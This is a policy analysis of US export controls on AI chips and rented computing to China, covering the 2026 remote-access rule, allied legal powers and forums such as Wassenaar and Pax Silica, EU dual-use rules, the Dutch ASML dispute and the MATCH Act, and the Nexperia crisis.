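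An operator can't avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that pool their computing over a network and copy data between them so that they work as one. If the Sydney operator gave Alibaba 400 H100s there and 400 in Melbourne, and ran the two sites as one system, the combined 800 would exceed the threshold.

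The operator may also sign a tenant such as Alibaba after the chips are delivered. No chip then crosses a border, but US rules treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. The operator must therefore get a licence itself, even if it took no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts does not apply.

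Commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed, are exempt, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which run very large recommendation systems. It may also be hard to police, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they have the technical ability to do so.

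Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to those that already have all the chips they plan to buy. The deadline falls partway through existing contracts, since Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

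### Will it work?

The easiest way round the threshold is probably to rent from several unrelated suppliers. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centres would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit, without any one supplier crossing it. Training a single large model this way is awkward because the chips must constantly exchange data, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. But companies can easily split up other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or running many small experiments. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity before public comments close on 19 January 2027.

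Hidden ownership is a more familiar problem. Tan points out that renters can hide their identity behind shell companies and their location with virtual private networks. A renter can also resell capacity to a Chinese customer that the data centre never deals with. The rule covers this indirect access, but someone still has to discover it. Renting is in one respect easier to police than smuggling, because the operator knows where its chips are, receives monthly payments and can cut a customer off. Nobody outside China can switch off a server once smugglers have delivered it.

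Much of the checking will fall to cloud companies. BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware, according to US Government Accountability Office assessments that Tan cites. Vetting customers costs money and drives some away, which could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. This risk seems limited for now, because Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to spare for export, but it will grow if they expand production. Tan suggests starting with companies on the US Entity List and with renters above a set amount of computing power. The November threshold follows the second suggestion, so operators don't have to vet every small customer as closely.

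BIS and industry lawyers also disagree about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions on this "contestable". Wiley says that, before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have reason to feel wronged if BIS now treated their projects as violations. The dispute could also make them reluctant to hand over old customer records, which investigators would need in order to work out how much capacity Chinese companies have rented.

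The rule also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. A sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, and § 744.24 applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals in the United States and abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided American data centres because US agencies can gather intelligence there more easily. Some may now accept that risk.

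Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Within days of its release, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, Chan reports. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for overseas data centres. Listed companies don't usually volunteer bad news about their main growth business, though executives can have reasons to blame Washington for delays. Lau also expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Tan had warned in May that cloud controls could speed up that shift, and that the United States could impose them only once, so it would lose future leverage by acting too early.

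The effect will also depend on how many licences BIS grants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes US policy as able to shift towards either deal-making with China or robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. BIS could follow any of these three courses under case-by-case review.

### Can other governments control rented computing?

Because § 744.24 applies worldwide, a Chinese tenant can't lawfully avoid it by moving from Johor to London. But US officials will often need the host country's help to get the records that identify the tenant. A government could help more easily if its own law restricted the rental.

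None of the six jurisdictions appears to have an equivalent of § 744.24. Their export control laws cover goods, software and technology, including electronic transfers of software and technology. "Technology" in these laws generally means the information needed to develop, make or use a listed item. Someone who rents time on an H100 uses the chip but learns nothing about how to build one, so a rental fits the definition poorly. A government could try to stretch the definition to cover rentals, but a cloud company would have a good case against it.

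Copying the American method wouldn't let host countries control rented computing. BIS regulates it through its control over the supply of chips. A host country imports the chips and they stay there, so its export laws don't apply to them. The host would have to regulate the computing service itself, or attach conditions to something else the data centre needs, such as planning permission or a grid connection.

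Sanctions law is a better fit, because governments already use it to ban services. In October 2025 the EU prohibited certain AI and high-performance computing services for Russian customers, so at least one of the six can write such a ban. The UK, Canada and Australia also have sanctions laws that can cover services. The difficulty is political, because sanctions name a target and few governments would want to put Chinese cloud customers in the same legal category as Russian ones. Tan expects host countries to object even to the US controls, which cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil.

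Even Japan, which controls exports of its own chipmaking machines, did not stop a Japanese cloud company's deal with Tencent. As a more modest step than sanctions, governments could require data centres to identify and record the real owners of any customer renting more than a few hundred chips. Such a law would not have to mention China, and it would give investigators the evidence they now have the most trouble getting.

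## What would shared controls consist of, and where could they be agreed?

All six jurisdictions already have export control laws, so they have more existing law for stopping servers from reaching China than for controlling rented computing. But the American system combines several legal powers, and few other countries have them all. "Harmonised" controls could mean anything from adding one kind of chip to a national list to copying Washington's list of blocked Chinese companies.

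*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares American powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It sorts controls into four types, based on listed items, end users, end uses, and the services a country's own citizens provide. It does not cover the UK, Canada, Australia, Singapore or Malaysia, but most countries built their systems on the same international agreements about weapons, so the gaps in their legal powers are probably similar.

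### What the United States can do and most allies can't

A list-based control requires a licence for anything that meets a technical description, such as a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. All the allies in the study can add items to their own lists. The Netherlands did so for chipmaking equipment under an EU law clause that lets member states act alone for public security, and Japan relied on its 1949 foreign trade act. American list controls are stronger because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can aim them at China alone and can apply them abroad through the foreign direct product rule. In early 2025 no ally had a meaningful equivalent of that rule.

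In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. An advanced chip factory is harder to move, but a reseller can easily move an order abroad. A national control list covers a server that leaves the country, but not one that a local company buys in Taiwan and has delivered to Malaysia, unless the law also controls brokering (arranging deals between other countries).

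End-user controls apply to named buyers. The American Entity List includes Huawei and many other Chinese technology companies. The EU and its member states have no such list in their export control law, so they have to use sanctions instead. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. When Allen and Goldston published their study in March 2025, no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip companies. A few months later, Taiwan became willing to use its existing legal power and added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list.

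A shared list might have helped with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the Super Micro case. Super Micro's and Nvidia's bans on the company did not apply to other sellers. If several governments had listed it, the restriction would have covered every seller on their territory, though it would have done less to stop orders placed in other companies' names.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. They are often called catch-all controls because they can cover unlisted items. Most allies can use theirs only against weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The EU also has an untested power over surveillance technology. The United States went further in October 2022, when it began to restrict goods for making advanced chips in China, and its November 2026 rule on remote access also depends on use. Under a typical allied law, officials could probably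 stop an unlisted server going to a Chinese missile laboratory if they had evidence of its purpose, but they would struggle to stop one going to Alibaba.

The fourth type restricts what people do, even when no controlled goods are involved. Since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including work on entirely foreign equipment. BIS justified this by arguing that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The allies in the study also control services connected with such weapons, but don't accept that helping to make advanced chips is such a service. South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this work through other laws, such as those protecting industrial technology. For AI chips, a similar control could cover brokers and financiers, who may never handle a server.

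A country that mainly hosts data centres or handles shipments doesn't need the full set of controls. If it listed the chips and servers that the United States controls under 3A090 and 4A090, exporting them without a licence would become a local crime. Its customs officers could then seize unlicensed shipments, and its courts could more easily extradite suspects to the United States. A brokering rule would cover trading companies whose servers never enter the country. Neither measure requires a government to publish a list of Chinese companies.

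### Missing powers, missing will and missing capacity

The allies in the study already have the legal power to put AI chips on their national control lists, so a lack of power can't explain a decision not to. They would need new laws to control goods once they are abroad, as the United States does, and the EU would also need new law to block exports to named companies without using sanctions.

Governments that have the power to impose controls still have reasons to hesitate. In March 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that following the United States would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this". Governments with identical control lists can also make different licensing decisions. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to exports of its newly listed equipment, while the United States was refusing almost all comparable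 applications for China. An ally that had copied American chip policy in 2023 and left it unchanged, however, would now be stricter than the United States, which has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case since January 2026.

Delay weakened the controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. Chinese imports of the equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. A slow ally would do less damage to controls on AI chips, because the American licence requirement already applies, but the wait for local police and customs officers who could enforce it would be longer.

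Enforcement capacity is harder to judge from outside than the wording of a control list. A government can copy a list entry in a few months, but it takes longer to train customs officers to recognise a controlled server and investigators to trace who paid for it. The number of inspections, seizures and prosecutions would therefore measure a country's contribution better than its list would.

### Why Russia can block the obvious forum

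The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international body for controls on dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including the UK, Canada, Australia and every EU country except Cyprus. Russia is a member too, but China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not. Members agree a common list, put it into their own law and decide for themselves which exports to license.

Every member has to agree to a new entry. Members usually get one chance a year to add one, and the process can take up to three years even when nobody objects, according to Allen and Goldston. Just Security's article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* explains that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that year and Western governments cut off its supply of advanced chips, so it has little reason to help them write better chip controls.

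Removing Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement would leave three other problems. The founding document says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so members couldn't use it openly against China. They also can't veto one another's exports, a limit that the Carnegie Endowment (2015) contrasts with the stronger rules of CoCom, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced. And Singapore and Malaysia, which have the most serious diversion problems in this group, would still be outside the arrangement.

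### Matching national lists

Wassenaar members may control more than the shared list requires. Like-minded governments have used this freedom to agree on technical descriptions among themselves and add them to their national lists, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls were an early example. By 2024 several countries, including the UK and Canada, had adopted closely matching controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology.

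No single member can block this, and each government can present its list as its own policy. But no government has to join, and countries can move at different speeds. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to some older lithography machines until September 2024, according to Just Security, and Chinese companies stockpiled the machines in the meantime. The companies then used them to make more advanced chips by printing a single layer in several passes.

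The United States has eased licensing for countries that match some of its export controls. In September 2024 BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools and other advanced technology, and a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country adopts an equivalent control on one of these items, BIS can add the country to a published table, and companies can then send that item there without an individual American licence. Countries qualify separately for each item, so a country may qualify for quantum computers but not for chipmaking tools.

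The exception doesn't cover AI chips, and extending it to these chips would offer little to the UK, Canada or Australia, where most buyers can already get them without a licence. It would be worth more to Singapore and Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement. Washington could offer to lift that requirement in return for equivalent local controls.

The United States has used a similar approach with equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and many other allies. It did not exempt machines from South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. Allen and Goldston note that South Korea might gain an exemption by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. A government in that position can either apply the restrictions itself or have Washington apply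 them to its companies.

### What Pax Silica members have agreed

Pax Silica is a partnership on chip and AI supply chains, led by the US State Department. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Canada has taken part as an observer, and Malaysia has not joined.

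The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about investment, trusted suppliers and reducing dependence on unreliable ones. The passage closest to export controls recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. "Respective" refers to each country's own policies, and a country with no controls on AI chips has no such policy to enforce. Two days after the signing, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding. At a briefing that month, an Australian journalist asked Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, whether members would have to curtail exports to China. He did not answer directly, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

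On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UK, Australia and Singapore, signed a second, more relevant agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they agreed on broad definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and planned five working groups, but accepted no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, adds that they did not adopt a common control list.

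Singapore remained subject to American export controls after signing Pax Silica, and the rule requiring licences for AI chip shipments there took effect four days later. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department enforces export controls, so Commerce can still treat a Pax Silica partner as a diversion risk.

The partnership could still become useful against smuggling. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious loads, and let approved shippers through faster. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports proposed funding of up to $50 million, but found no confirmation by mid-November that the contract had been awarded. The same methods would be more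 relevant to AI chips in Singapore or Port Klang than in Panama. Their effectiveness would also depend on the accuracy of the documents, which smugglers can falsify.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges the criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and leaves out Canada, but still considers it the best-placed forum of its kind. That is plausible for sharing information and building trust, but less convincing for export controls. The group includes Paraguay and Kazakhstan as well as Japan, so its members would find it hard to negotiate technical thresholds for chips, and they have shown no sign of trying.

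### A new CoCom?

Some proposals refer to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and 16 allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was informal and voluntary, but its members shared a clear target and coordinated licensing decisions as well as control lists. There was some pressure to participate, because a 1951 American law threatened to cut off military and economic aid to countries that allowed prohibited exports. CoCom dissolved after the Soviet Union collapsed.

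Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking equipment and could later cover the rest of the supply chain. The only members from the six jurisdictions considered here would be the Netherlands and Germany, both in the EU.

The Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act, or STRIDE Act, could start the process by requiring the Secretary of State to work out shared objectives with allies for controls on equipment, materials, chip design software and skilled workers. Allies could still refuse to agree. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in late April 2026, together with the MATCH Act, which would put pressure on allies that don't align their equipment controls. After committee approval, a bill must still pass the full House and the Senate.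 If the STRIDE Act has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Trade agreements can contain firm commitments, which Pax Silica doesn't, and Washington needs only one government's consent at a time. Under its agreement with the United States, Taiwan must incorporate the foreign direct product rule into its export regulations in exchange for better access to the American market. Just Security suggests negotiating similar terms with other countries. But separate deals may produce different rules in each country, and a partner that accepts controls in return for lower tariffs may reconsider if the tariffs change.

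| Forum | Participation by the six | Common control list | Main obstacle for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | UK, Canada, Australia and nearly all EU countries | Yes, but updates need consensus | Russia's veto |
| Matching national lists | Open to any of them | Similar entries in each country's law | Each government decides whether and when to act |
| Pax Silica | UK, Australia, Singapore and the EU; Canada observes | No | No binding export control duties |
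| Proposed CoCom 2.0 | The Netherlands and Germany only | Planned, starting with equipment | Leaves out the main diversion hubs |

### Producers first, or hubs too?

The case for a small group of producers is strong for equipment, and each member would have a commercial reason to make sure the others enforced the controls. Just Security adds that if allies enforced equivalent rules under their own laws, the United States would no longer need to apply its rules to their companies. China would then lose its grounds for using regulations, issued in April 2026, that let it forbid companies operating there from complying with "unjustified" foreign rules. It could still retaliate against the allies' own laws.

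For finished AI chips, the same group would leave a large gap because it would cover only the first two stops on the alleged Super Micro route, the United States and Taiwan. Taiwan's participation would be valuable because its officials could question a suspicious order before it left. But once a server had reached an apparently legitimate buyer in Malaysia or Singapore, the group's members would have to ask a non-member for records, as Washington does now.

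Making the hubs full members also has drawbacks. If decisions required consensus, a country that earns money from re-exports or Chinese data centre tenants could weaken the control list. Investigators might hesitate to share details of an active case with a government that had shown little interest in prosecuting such cases.

CoCom faced a similar problem because goods could reach the Soviet bloc through neutral countries. In the 1980s the United States responded by offering easier licensing to non-members that adopted comparable controls, and it reached understandings with countries such as Austria, Finland and Switzerland. These countries did not have to join CoCom, and they gained no veto over its list.

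A similar arrangement seems the most practical for AI chips. Producers would agree on the technical thresholds, while the UK, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia would adopt them in national law and help trace missing servers. In return, Singapore and Malaysia would get relief from the American licence requirement. The weak point is that they would be enforcing a list that they had no say in and that Washington has changed repeatedly. They could reasonably ask for advance consultation on changes and a promise that the United States would not sell China the chips it had asked them to block.

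## Why is the European Union hard to bring in as one bloc?

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) share one list of controlled dual-use goods, but each decides which exports to license. One negotiation with the EU may therefore not be enough to align their controls on AI chips. Controls on dual-use goods belong partly to trade policy and partly to security. The EU is a single customs territory, and the European Commission, its executive arm, negotiates trade agreements for all the member states, but the EU treaties leave national security to each of them.

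### One list, 27 licensing authorities

The EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) has set out this division of powers since September 2021. Its Annex I lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the EU. An exporter applies to the authorities of the country where it is established, and the licence is valid at any EU port or airport. Listed goods, apart from a few especially sensitive ones, can move between member states without a licence.

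Member states can reach different decisions on similar exports. Before approving a sale, a state must consult any other that has refused a licence for an essentially identical one in the past three years, but it can still approve the sale if it explains why.

The Commission can update Annex I without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But it can add only controls that the member states have accepted under treaties or in international bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Russia's veto in Wassenaar can also hold up additions to Annex I.

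A member state that doesn't want to wait can put an item on its own national list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these lists so that other member states can use them. If Germany learned that a company was about to export an item on the Dutch list for a worrying purpose, it could tell the company to apply for a licence. But Germany would have to spot the export first, because the Dutch list doesn't automatically bind German companies.

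The EU's catch-all powers over unlisted goods cover weapons of mass destruction, surveillance equipment for repression, and military use in countries under an arms embargo. It is doubtful whether the military power applies to China. The EU's embargo on China rests on European leaders' 1989 political declaration after the Tiananmen Square massacre, while the regulation refers to embargoes in formal decisions of the EU, the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. National authorities can interpret the regulation differently, so the same unlisted server could need a licence in one member state and not in another.

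### Does an AI server need a licence to leave the EU?

An older entry in Annex I, 4A003, covers powerful computers. It comes from the Wassenaar list and uses a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). For a server whose processors are all the same and share memory, this is:

APP = number of processors × W × R

R is each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second. W is a weight, which is 0.3 for processors like Nvidia's. A computer needs a licence if its APP exceeds 70. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 67 trillion of these operations a second, and its B300, a later chip of the Blackwell generation, about 1.25 trillion. For servers with eight chips, the results are:

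H100 server: 8 × 0.3 × 67 ≈ 161

B300 server: 8 × 0.3 × 1.25 = 3

The older server is well over the threshold and the newer one is far below it, even though the newer one is much better at AI. Scientists use 64-bit numbers to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia removed most of the B300's 64-bit capacity to make room for AI arithmetic. The American measure, total processing performance (TPP), avoids this problem because it also counts operations on shorter numbers.

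The Commission updated Annex I in November 2025 to add quantum computers and a long list of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, etching and depositing thin layers of material. Russia had blocked some of these entries at Wassenaar, but the Commission added them on the grounds that member states had already committed to the controls.

The update also added some "advanced computing integrated circuits and electronic assemblies". The Commission's summary gives the example of programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. Nvidia's AI chips are not programmable logic devices, so it would be risky to assume the addition is equivalent to the American entry 3A090. An exporter would have to check each product against the technical description.

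| Shipment | Is an EU licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s, from Germany to China, Singapore or Malaysia | Yes, under the older computer entry |
| Server with eight B300s, or a single H100, on the same routes | Not under the older entry, but possibly under the 2025 additions |
| Server with eight H100s, from Germany to the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan or the US | A standing EU authorisation normally covers it |
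| Server from Taiwan to Hong Kong that changes planes in Frankfurt | No, but officials can stop listed goods meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Sale arranged by an EU broker, with goods that never enter the EU | Only for listed goods with similar weapons-related uses |

EU law has always required a licence to export listed goods to Singapore and Malaysia as well as China. In that respect it is stricter than American law was until November 2026. It is weaker on newer servers, on goods that only pass through the EU, and on goods that an EU company sells without bringing them to Europe. American re-export rules still apply, but European customs officers can't enforce them.

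### Dutch controls on ASML's machines

The Netherlands used its national powers long before the Commission updated the common list. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, has never had permission to ship its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. The dispute is therefore about its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially immersion models, which print finer patterns by shining light through a thin layer of water.

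In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion machines. A month later the United States applied its own rules to two older models when they were bound for certain Chinese factories. The Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing in September 2024, so ASML applied for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended its licensing to some measuring and inspection equipment.

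American pressure helped bring Dutch controls closer to American ones. But the Dutch government also had its own reason to extend them, because requiring a Dutch licence gave it back the decision over exports. The current dispute is harder to settle this way because Washington now wants to restrict maintenance as well as sales.

A ban on new sales limits how much a Chinese factory can expand, while a ban on servicing could reduce what it already produces, because lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment. A servicing ban would therefore probably do more damage in the short run. But it would give Chinese companies a strong incentive to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and ASML's engineers would no longer see what was happening inside those factories.

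ASML could lose a lot of sales in China. In 2024, when Chinese factories were stockpiling, China provided about €10.2 billion of the company's €28.3 billion in sales, or 36%. The share has since fallen to about one-fifth, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+. An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk from the proposed American law. A fifth of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion is about €6.5 billion, or $7.6 billion at an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro. The $9 billion figure therefore seems to represent the loss of ASML's entire Chinese business in a year of higher sales. It is a reasonable upper limit, but the actual loss would probably be smaller, since other customers might buy some of the machines.

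### The MATCH Act

The proposed law is the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), it would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and give allies 150 days to align their controls. If they didn't, Washington could restrict their companies' exports itself. The bill could also affect Japanese equipment makers such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

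The first Dutch controls took nearly six months to come into force, so 150 days would be tight even for one willing government and probably too short for the EU as a whole. The Commission adopted its last update of Annex I on 8 September 2025, and it took effect a little over two months later. Member states had already agreed most of its content elsewhere over the preceding years.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Beijing responded by denouncing the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill is useful to supporters of the controls because Congress passes one nearly every year and few members want to vote against it.

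In early December it looked as if the MATCH Act might be dropped from the US defense bill. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the negotiated text released late on 8 December included it along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the *South China Morning Post* and Bloomberg. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, but as of 9 December they were not law.

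The Dutch government has opposed the bill all year. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left talks in Washington mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). During the same visit he announced that the Netherlands would join the US-led Pax Silica partnership. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) says he hoped joining would strengthen the country's trading position, and that it brought no binding restrictions. It also reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML the week before that Washington feared one of the company's most advanced machines had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

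The Dutch government accepts export controls and has imposed several, but it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell. In November it formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

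The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) summarises the letter as a warning that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect. That could happen if ASML lost money it would have spent on research, or if Chinese companies developed replacements sooner. Neither effect is certain, and China was already spending heavily on its own machines before anyone proposed the bill. EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026) reported in the week of the expected vote that ministers and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, were taking their case to the United States, and asked whether it was still worth the effort.

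### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese technology group Wingtech, recently gave Dutch politicians a reason to worry about being caught between Washington and Beijing. It makes cheap, simple chips, unrelated to AI, for uses such as airbags and car lights. Carmakers can't easily replace them because each chip has to pass strict reliability tests.

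The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. The listing did not cover Nexperia, which Wingtech wholly owned, because restrictions on a listed company did not then automatically extend to its subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is covered. The rule therefore applied to Nexperia.

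Within days, the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War-era law on the supply of essential goods to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put an independent administrator in charge of Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied acting under American pressure and said it was worried about how Nexperia was being run. But *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that replacing Zhang might help it win an exemption from the American restrictions.

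In early October China stopped Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting. More than 70% of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, including many that start as silicon wafers in Europe. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might have to close. Nexperia's Dutch management also stopped sending wafers to the company's Chinese plant.

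Presidents Trump and Xi reached a one-year trade truce at the end of October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, and China began to allow some chip exports again. On 19 November 2025 the Dutch minister suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. (Tan dates the suspension to January 2026, which is when European carmakers worked around the remaining shortage.) The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company.

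The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China matched this the same day by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. Both governments are evidently using these suspensions in their trade talks, in which the Netherlands takes no part. If the American rule returns in January while Wingtech is still on the Entity List, Nexperia could face the same restrictions again. The rule is based on ownership, so removing Wingtech's voting rights would not obviously exempt Nexperia.

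### Did a lack of coordination cause the crisis?

Tan argues that the dispute shows the harm done by controls that Washington imposes alone. The affiliates rule took effect suddenly, and the United States and its allies had no plan for responding to Chinese retaliation. Dutch officials had some warning, but Tan describes the American approach as closer to a ransom note than an attempt at coordination. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save companies just 245 licence applications. That estimate counts only paperwork, so nobody could have used it to foresee the trouble for European carmakers.

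China stopped Nexperia's exports after the Dutch government took control of the company, and Chinese officials blamed the Dutch intervention. The American rule probably influenced the Dutch decision, but the government could have asked for an exemption without taking control. Part of the coordination problem was inside the EU, because the Dutch minister acted under national law and did not need Germany's agreement, even though German carmakers were among those at risk.

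Better coordination might not have prevented Chinese retaliation either. Tan accepts that cooperating with Washington will provoke Beijing and suggests that allies promise to retaliate together. In this case, they could have threatened to withhold machine tools or aircraft parts until chip shipments resumed. That might have deterred China, but each government would have had to risk its own exports to protect another country's car industry, and China would have had to believe the threat.

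Earlier warning would have helped more reliably. Nexperia's chips are cheap and small enough that carmakers could have built up several months' stock. They could also have started testing other suppliers' parts. These steps would have reduced the damage whichever government had provoked China.

The dispute is good evidence that a sudden ownership rule can harm an ally in an industry its drafters hadn't considered. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a shared list of AI chips. A German licence requirement for Nvidia servers would not by itself put a Dutch chipmaker under American sanctions, though China could still retaliate against it.

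### What Brussels, Berlin and Paris want

The European Commission objects more to how Washington is acting than to export controls themselves. In early December its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on one another. The Commission has been trying to coordinate national controls since at least January 2024, when it published a white paper warning that separate national lists were creating a patchwork. It also has reason to want a common approach because the AI Diffusion Rule treated ten member states better than the other 17.

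Germany joined Pax Silica in June 2026, around the same time as the Netherlands, and introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some chip technology in 2024. But two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the optics and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines, so they would lose business if ASML did. German carmakers also sell heavily in China and have seen how a shortage of one-cent chips can disrupt production. Germany is therefore likely to support narrow controls on listed technology and to be wary of measures that name Chinese companies.

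France has sided more openly with the Dutch. When President Emmanuel Macron hosted Jetten in Paris in early December, Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise". The Hague Insider reports that the two countries have joined forces against it. This fits Macron's long-standing view that Europe shouldn't simply follow American policy on China. France is not opposed to export controls in general, and in 2024 it introduced national ones on quantum computers and advanced electronics.

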